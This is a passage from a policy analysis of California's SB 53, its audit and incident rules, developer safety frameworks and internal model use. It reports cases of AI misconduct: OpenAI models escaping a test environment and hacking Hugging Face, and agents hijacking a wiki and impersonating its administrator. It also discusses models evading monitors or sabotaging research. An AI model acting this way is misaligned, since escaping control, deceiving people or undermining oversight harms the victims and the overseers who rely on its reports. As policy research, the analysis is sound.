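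Neither law is likely to change the tests that developers now cite in their transparency reports very much. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help evade DNA screening would probably fall outside that definition, so a group like SecureBio could keep running such tests without registering.

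Newsom soon brought forward deadlines in both laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, moved the deadline for the verification criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the one for the registry from January 2029 to December 2027. He also asked officials to consider requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Verifying a report is a narrower task than testing a model. A verifier could confirm that Bracken Labs' trial had 60 participants and that the company reported the results correctly, without commenting on whether the trial was large enough.

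The recommendations that the Governor of California released on 18 November would go further by requiring companies to undergo "independent safety testing and verification" throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The legislature would have to enact this requirement. It would also have to amend the transparency report requirements if it wanted developers to publish the evaluators' findings.

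More requirements may follow elsewhere. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Critics doubt that enough qualified evaluators exist. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They said the field lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53's general approach, also think California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

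Compulsory evaluation would not need many evaluators at first. If the law covers five to ten companies and each needs a team of ten, 50 to 100 people would be enough. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*), though many of them may not want the job. Evaluators could also form consortia to combine expertise in biology, cybersecurity and corporate governance. The trade groups are right about standards, however. If a legislature required audits before anyone had agreed on what a good one involved, companies could buy a quick check and present it as proof of safety.

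The Chamber also objected to an earlier version of SB 813, which would have had a seven-member commission set the standards. It argued that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI. The final act replaces the commission with working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives the state more expertise but also lets companies help write the rules for their own auditors.

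An evaluator that depends on its clients for income may avoid upsetting them. SB 813's ban on fees tied to results solves only part of this problem, because an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may still not get the next contract. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator relies on a single developer. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

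Publicly funded evaluators still depend partly on developers. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not rely on client fees, but unless a law compels access, they need developers to cooperate before a release. A developer that disliked their findings could give them less time with the next model. A legal right of access would therefore increase evaluators' independence as much as a change in funding would.

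Security is a more serious objection to embedded evaluators than to remote ones, because people in the building may see trade secrets unrelated to their task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests vetting and supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site. On-site work also has a security advantage, since the company does not have to send its most sensitive systems or data elsewhere. Companies may also resist embedded evaluators for fear that they will uncover misconduct and expose the company to lawsuits, but the public has reason to want misconduct uncovered.

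The direct cost would be modest for a large frontier developer. Ten evaluators at $500,000 a year would cost $5 million a year, or 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The company would also lose staff time to interviews and document requests, and it might have to delay launches. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison could reduce the delay.

Small evaluators could find registration fees harder to afford. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported a state estimate that running an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. A fee based on an auditor's revenue would be less likely to drive out the small specialist groups that now do much of the testing.

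## When a report does not match the developer's own framework

A reader with no access to a model can still compare its transparency report with promises the developer has already published. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, makes this possible through a chain of duties:

1. A large frontier developer writes a frontier AI framework and publishes it on its website.
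2. The developer must comply with that framework.
3. When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it summarises the assessments it made under the framework, their results, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements.
4. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it complied.

Suppose the invented company Bracken Labs had promised in its framework that two outside teams would attack its cyber filter before release. Its specimen report mentions only one outside company, so Bracken Labs would have either skipped the second test or left it out of a report that should have summarised it. But if Bracken Labs had promised to use outside testers "where appropriate", the same report would match the framework. The act specifies the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so the developer decides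 how much to promise.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, breaking the framework, omitting a required summary and misleading the public about compliance are separate violations, each with its own penalty. The act's good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that broke its framework by sincerely misreading its own rules could still be liable.

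### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that, as a precaution, OpenAI treated it as the company's first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

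High is a level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A table in the framework lists the risks and safeguards for each level. For High cyber capability, one safeguard entry begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". This entry applies when OpenAI deploys a model internally on a large scale, and it cites Appendix C.2, which gives examples of such safeguards.

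These safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

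The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the table, but in the column that describes risks. OpenAI wrote there that a model with both capabilities might get past the company's sandboxing and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk.

OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, which is the only reason the cyber entry gives for misalignment safeguards. A model that cannot act alone for long poses much less of that risk. The heading of the safeguards column also labels its contents "guidelines", and the framework's process for choosing safeguards starts from the plausible ways a particular deployment could cause severe harm.

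The Midas Project's reading fits the words better. The entry begins with "Require" and already has a condition, large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be another condition, it could have added it to the same line. Appendix C.2, which the entry cites, is stronger evidence. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient, and suggests supporting that claim with tests of long-range autonomy. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement. If the requirement never applied to models without autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to list that claim.

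At least one outsider had read the framework this way before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". The hedge suggests the text was not perfectly clear even to a careful reader. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after the release that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

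OpenAI's position has a problem even if its reading is right, because the company had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy, as it admitted in the system card. It told Nolan that it had relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but did not make the same cautious assumption about autonomy.

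The Midas Project reads OpenAI's own account of its safeguards as evidence against the company. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the model had acted, and it acknowledged in the card that such monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes. In July, after two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, experts whom Fortune (2026) quoted in an article about the escape questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

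Whether the release broke SB 53 is less certain. The allegation holds only if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February, and the company now uses a document it published in May for that purpose. In its reply to Nolan, OpenAI addressed the wording and did not dispute the framework's legal status. The law also applies only if GPT-5.3-Codex passed the compute threshold.

If the case reached a court, OpenAI could argue that nobody should pay a penalty for breaking an unclear rule. That argument usually protects people who didn't write the rule, but OpenAI wrote this one and could have clarified it before the release.

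### The dispute over missing risk tiers

When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 in May, it kept the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer framework uses figures close to SB 53's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework also applies regardless of how much compute OpenAI used to train a model.

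The new framework covers four categories of risk and describes numbered tiers of capability. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, with the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, because it had published no tiers for these models. According to Forlini, OpenAI had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and that it shared its findings through its system cards and frameworks.

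The Frontier Governance Framework does not expressly promise to publish a tier. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A claim that OpenAI broke an explicit promise to publish tiers would therefore probably fail.

The Midas Project has a better argument under the statute, because SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments under the framework. If OpenAI reviewed the tiers as it described, the tier a model reached is one of the main results. If it did not review them, it probably did not follow the framework. OpenAI's best answer is that its ratings under the Preparedness Framework give readers the same information. The table shows how far that is true.

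| Category in the Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Tier 2 closely matches High, and Tier 3 matches Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | The same match, for chemical and biological threats |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Partial, through AI self-improvement |
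| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |

OpenAI's answer is good for cyber risk, because it defined Tier 3 and Critical in almost the same words. A reader who knows that GPT-6 Astra reached Critical can work out that it belongs in Tier 3, though OpenAI could have said so in one sentence. The complaint is weakest for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI has defined no tiers for it and SB 53 does not list it as a catastrophic risk.

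The complaint is strongest for loss of control. OpenAI stated in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. A Tier 2 model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. The self-improvement category in the Preparedness Framework instead measures how much a model speeds up AI research.

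OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* does report that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. But readers can't tell from a comparison with an older model which tier the new one reached. OpenAI could reply that it called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but that is a weak reason to publish no tier, because it could have published one and called it tentative.

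### What the Attorney General has done

In February a representative of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that the office could not confirm or deny any investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. By the end of September the office was formally investigating a separate matter, the Hugging Face hack, and had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more information about the security and risks of OpenAI's models. According to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026), Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

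California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

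The case concerns cybersecurity incidents, so the court may never have to decide what either framework required. The case could still produce evidence relevant to the February complaint, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists monitoring as one of its safeguards against misalignment.

### Complaints about Google and xAI

The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other developers. In the group's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes an update to Google's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. The mode scored 84.6% on a test of symbolic reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google first told the group that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had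 done further safety evaluations before the launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. If that is right, and the model passed the compute threshold, Google published its transparency report a week late. Google's statement about further evaluations answers the complaint that it ignored its framework, but SB 53 would also have required a public summary of those evaluations.

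xAI's case is clearer because its rule contained a number. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet law, but the example shows how a numerical promise narrows a dispute. Nobody had to argue about whether the model had exceeded the limit, only about whether the limit applied.

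### Framework changes that developers do not announce

To compare a report with a framework, a reader must know what the framework required on the day of release. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to their framework. Read literally, this would let a developer change a rule, release a model under the new version the next day, and publish that version four weeks later. Until then, the public would be comparing the report with an outdated framework.

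Readers may also miss a change after the developer has published it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and examined 12 revisions by seven of them. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or removed it. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequence, then checked whether a reader could learn of the change from the developer's changelog or announcement.

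Developers had published some account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 118 of the changes at all. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not what had changed. The share of changes that a reader could not fully identify was therefore:

(118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

Counting only the changes that the accounts left out completely, the share was 30%. The table combines each developer's revisions.

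| Developer | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 42 | 30 | 57% |
| Anthropic | 165 | 103 | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 59 | 23 | 63% |
| Meta | 81 | 11 | 67% |
| Naver | 24 | 11 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 21 | 9 | 86% |
| xAI | 88 | 43 | No account published |

Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened, removed or relocated an existing one. Developers did not fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It deleted the figure and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025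 version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and its 12-item changelog omitted this change.

Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions, which was the best practice in the study. The table leaves these five out because a redline shows every change. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its biggest revision, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its account of that revision did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes, one of the largest gaps in the study.

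The 64% figure is less reliable than the 30% figure. Claude models did the first round of classification and most of the checks, and Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed with Zhu much more often about which changes the developer had not mentioned. Zhu also cautions that an unannounced change is not evidence that the developer meant to hide it.

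SB 53's duty to justify changes does not seem to have helped so far. Developers did not fully announce 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the act took effect and 67% in the five revisions after, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. The duty may require the wrong thing, since a developer can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Publishing a redline would meet most of this requirement with almost no effort.

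### Specific promises and vague ones

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher argues that self-written rules will therefore converge on the weakest. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found weak commitments even in a voluntary document. The framework gives OpenAI's leadership the final decision on every release, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

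The two companies with the most detailed voluntary policies have each written a separate document for SB 53. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same weakness, since it commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards without attaching any particular safeguard to a tier. It also omits the line about misalignment safeguards that caused the February dispute. If a similar model were released today, the Midas Project would have a harder time showing that OpenAI had broken its legal framework.

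Strict promises can also distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting them could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company under that pressure might design its tests so that no model reached the threshold, and its transparency report would still match its framework.

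There are still good reasons to bind companies to their own rules. A developer knows its models and tests better than a legislature does, and it can revise a framework in weeks when the technology changes. It also has little basis for claiming that a rule it wrote is impossible to follow. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards a strength for this reason. The approach also worked to some extent in the February dispute, when outsiders found a specific sentence, compared it with a system card and made the company explain itself in public within a week of the release.

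Someone other than the developer could write the minimum standards. Gallagher points to American accounting, in which an independent board writes the rules that companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. AI has no equivalent body yet, and standards for AI might go out of date quickly. Until one exists, a legislature could require every framework to include a few specific commitments, such as the tests a developer will run for each catastrophic risk and the result that would trigger more safeguards. The developer would choose the details. In each transparency report, the developer could then name the version of the framework that applied, list those commitments, and state beside each one what it did.

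## Models used inside the company before any release

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, that is, makes it available to a third party. A company can therefore train its strongest model, give every employee access and let the model work on company systems for a year without having to publish a report on it.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text that AGORA reproduces, covers a developer's use of a model as well as its deployment. But the developer sends its assessments of that risk to the state confidentially, and the public sees only the general rules in the developer's framework.

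### Why internal use matters

The public often cannot use a company's strongest model. Fortune reported that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it was testing a system more capable than its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has never made Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but said its staff had used the model widely "during the later stages of its development".

Companies use these models to build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* collects some of their statements about this. OpenAI's researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. This suggests that the model was doing much of the work, though research did not necessarily go four times as fast, because experiments still take computing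 time.

A model that does this work needs access to code, training data and sometimes the weights of other models. The paper warns that a misaligned or compromised model could use that access to manipulate safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Suppose a fictional company, Bracken Labs, uses an unreleased model, Bracken 2, to write the software that tests Bracken 3. If Bracken 2 introduces a flaw that hides bad results, the transparency report on Bracken 3 will present those tests as reassuring, and readers will have no reason to suspect Bracken 2 because they won't know it exists.

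Some dangers are smaller while a model is used only inside a company, because outsiders can't ask it for help with a pathogen without first stealing it or getting a job there. An internal assessment should therefore concentrate on loss of control, theft and misuse by insiders. The paper also raises the possibility that a few people at a company could use a very capable model to gain power while nobody outside knew it existed.

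### How long the public waits

Developers rarely publish the date when employees began using a model, so outsiders can usually calculate only a rough or minimum gap between internal use and release. The table gives four cases from 2026.

| Model or event | Inside the company | First public report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably in wide use before 26 March, when training had finished | System card, 7 April | At least 12 days |
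| OpenAI's unreleased model | In testing by the week of 20 July | GPT-6 Astra's card in September, if it was the same model | More than five weeks |
| OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki | Active by 26 May | Early September | About 100 days |
| Anthropic's models as of 15 July | 15 July | Risk Report, August | 17 to 47 days |

The third row concerns an incident described in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), in which OpenAI's agents took over an old wiki, used it as a message board to work on tasks together, and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI appears to have known about it for months before the public did.

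These gaps probably understate the usual wait, because the table can include only what eventually became public. A model that a company uses only to generate training data for smaller models might never appear in any report.

### What SB 53 requires

Three of the ten subjects in a large frontier developer's framework concern models inside the company. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff.

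The act does not define "extensively". A developer could reasonably apply the word to a coding assistant that every engineer uses. It is less clear whether it covers a model that only five researchers use but runs day and night on the company's training systems.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal that accepts these summaries, as well as incident reports from developers and the public.

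The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. The office must also limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". These protections make it safer for a company to be candid, but the arrangement has several weaknesses:

- The act does not list what a summary must contain. A developer could send one paragraph.
- The duty covers assessments the developer has made. If its framework calls for few of them, it will have little to summarise.
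- The office must review incident reports, but the act doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries.
- The act expressly lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. It includes no such provision for the summaries.
- The office's yearly public report, which begins in January 2027, covers incidents only.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, because it covers confidential summaries as well as public statements. But nobody outside the state government can compare a summary with other evidence, or even find out whether a company sent one. The office could publish a list of the companies that filed and the dates, which would reveal no secrets.

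The July 2025 version of California's bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments on their websites, with redactions, on a schedule that each developer had to state in days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the legislature had replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries, one of several changes that the committee attributed to "opposition concerns".

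New York's equivalent of California's SB 53, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists both among the laws that require private reports to regulators about internal use. New York's reports could be more useful than California's, because the state's new AI office can make rules and might specify what the reports must contain. Even the stricter original version of the RAISE Act was tied partly to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that it required companies to avoid "releasing" models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

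### The July 2026 incident as a test

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident tested whether the public would learn, through the law, about a dangerous event involving a model that only the company could use.

The public learned of the escape from OpenAI in the week of 20 July, at most about three weeks after it happened. Constantin reported that no disclosure law required OpenAI to say anything. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Readers could consult the system card for one of the two OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other was unreleased and had no card. SB 53 may have entitled the state to a summary of any risk assessment OpenAI had made of the unreleased model, but outsiders could not find out whether the state had received one.

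California decided that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers four kinds of event:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
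- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was reported hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last kind of incident, deceiving the developer, could apply. OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw to leave a test environment is not the same as deceiving the developer. The definition also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so that exclusion doesn't seem to apply. The known deception by the agents on the German wiki was aimed at the wiki's users, not at OpenAI.

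The July 2025 version of the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. It counted any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", which could include a victim's repair costs. It also counted deception of the developer, even if the deception did not increase catastrophic risk. Legislators later narrowed several categories to events that cause actual harm. This excluded minor malfunctions, but also the near misses from which regulators could learn most.

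The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have stopped developing the unreleased model. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached that level in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed based on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the hack may not have shown. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the level but promised a technical report after its review.

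A promise to halt development applies before release, so a transparency report comes too late to show whether the company has kept it. Fortune described the framework containing the promise as voluntary. That was probably right by July, because OpenAI had adopted a separate framework for SB 53 in May. If so, the state would have had difficulty enforcing the promise even if the models had clearly reached the Critical level.

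In August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face incident. It would not clearly cover the wiki incident, where the agents apparently misused a public site without stealing anything confidential, and it would miss a model that sabotaged only its own developer's research.

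### A list of things to disclose

SB 53 does not specify what an internal-use summary should contain, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests what to include. It covers models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or core systems, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models.

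Most earlier work defined an internally deployed model as one that only the developer can use. The paper deliberately includes models that are also for sale. Under the older definition, reporting on internal models would no longer cover a model once it was released, even if it kept the same access to the company's systems.

The paper groups its proposed disclosures into four categories. The table gives examples from each.

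| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; scores on a few tests of AI research skill; its share of the computing used to run models internally |
| Usage | Which tasks it does; whether it works unsteered for seconds, hours or days; what proportion of changes to training systems a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and controls; whether testers tried to make the model fool its monitors; results of misalignment tests |
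| Governance | Banned uses; roughly how many employees have access; what happens when the model behaves worryingly |

A regulator would probably learn the most from the usage figures. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. At the first, a human expert reviews 95% of changes to the training systems, and the model never runs alone for more than an hour. At the second, experts review 10% of changes, and the model runs alone for days. The second company is taking a much greater risk, although both models would get the same capability scores.

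The percentage of changes that humans review can still mislead, because a company could reach 95% by having reviewers glance at and approve hundreds of changes a day. The paper therefore calls for companies to report how they review changes as well. The percentage also depends on what the company counts as one change.

The test scores would be less useful. The paper proposes that developers report them after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It suggests RE-Bench, which measures skill at machine-learning research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which measures software engineering, but acknowledges that the strongest models may be approaching the maximum on both. Such complex tests are also expensive and difficult to run reliably.

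The paper recommends publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. For example, a developer could tell the public that it uses a model "for coding assistance" and tell regulators which systems the model's code controls.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's voluntary policy already commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. The August 2026 report included sections on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research and development. Both concern dangers that can arise before release, and readers would learn little about them from a model's supported languages or intended uses.

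METR, the evaluation organisation, reviewed each section under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Readers still need to know about the veto to interpret the review, because a company with that power could allow only favourable reviews to appear.

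The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, had better terms. It drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

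METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A regulator would want to know about such a disagreement early. METR published it 113 days after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

A review of one company cannot show whether its problems are unusual. METR's president addressed that question before a Senate subcommittee in September. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covered the Hugging Face incident and patterns in AI agent risks across the industry, and discussed how to anticipate future incidents. An evaluator that works with several companies can notice when similar failures occur at more than one. California's emergency office could do the same with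 its confidential summaries, but only if companies reported comparable facts. The office would learn little from comparing one company's figure for the hours its agents run alone with another's statement that it uses "appropriate oversight".

Anthropic could also publish its reports less often, narrow their scope or stop publishing them. Unless the commitment to publish were part of its legal framework, the state would have no remedy under SB 53.

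### AB 1

In response to the incidents, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would cover models before release. Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53, points out on her page *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary statements. She calls it "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold, which is more cautious than the state's own conclusion about Hugging Face.

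The table compares the bill as introduced with the current law. The computing threshold comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill, and the rest comes from Bauer-Kahan's summary.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
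| Risk assessment before internal use | Depends on the developer's framework | Required |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Evaluators inside the company | Not required | Assigned by the state to large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services can issue them |

AB 1 would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the losses of control that summer. According to Mowshowitz, it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human help, as a catastrophic risk. This matters for internal use because a company would probably automate its research with models it had not yet released. SB 53 covers recursive self-improvement only if it produces a model that escapes control or does something else the act lists.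 Ziosi and colleagues also named recursive self-improvement and the need for better information on serious incidents among the problems California still has to address.

The duty to assess a model before internal use would close the largest gap in timing, but the public might still learn little. Bauer-Kahan's summary describes a required assessment and oversight by embedded evaluators, which might tell the state much more, but it does not promise a public report on every internal model.

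The duty also might not have prevented the July incident. The models escaped while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, which is the kind of work that an assessment involves. Only a rule about how securely developers run their tests, or OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models in training and evaluation, would address that risk directly. Under AB 1's faster incident reporting, the state would at least have learned of the problem within a day of OpenAI discovering it.

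The Attorney General and the state's Department of Justice co-sponsor the bill, and the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. Mowshowitz endorses it but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems. Governor Newsom has also moved towards stricter rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described his September order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. That bill would have restricted the use of dangerous models as well as their release. Its author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted it.

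Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, would go beyond assessment by making developers wait before using new models for AI research and limiting the share of computing they could devote to that research. It aims to slow AI progress, whereas AB 1 mainly aims to find out what is happening and to intervene in an emergency.

### A trigger or a fixed schedule

Lawmakers can require a report when a company starts using a model internally, or require one at regular intervals. SB 53 and Anthropic's policy use intervals, while AB 1 would tie at least the assessment to the start of use.

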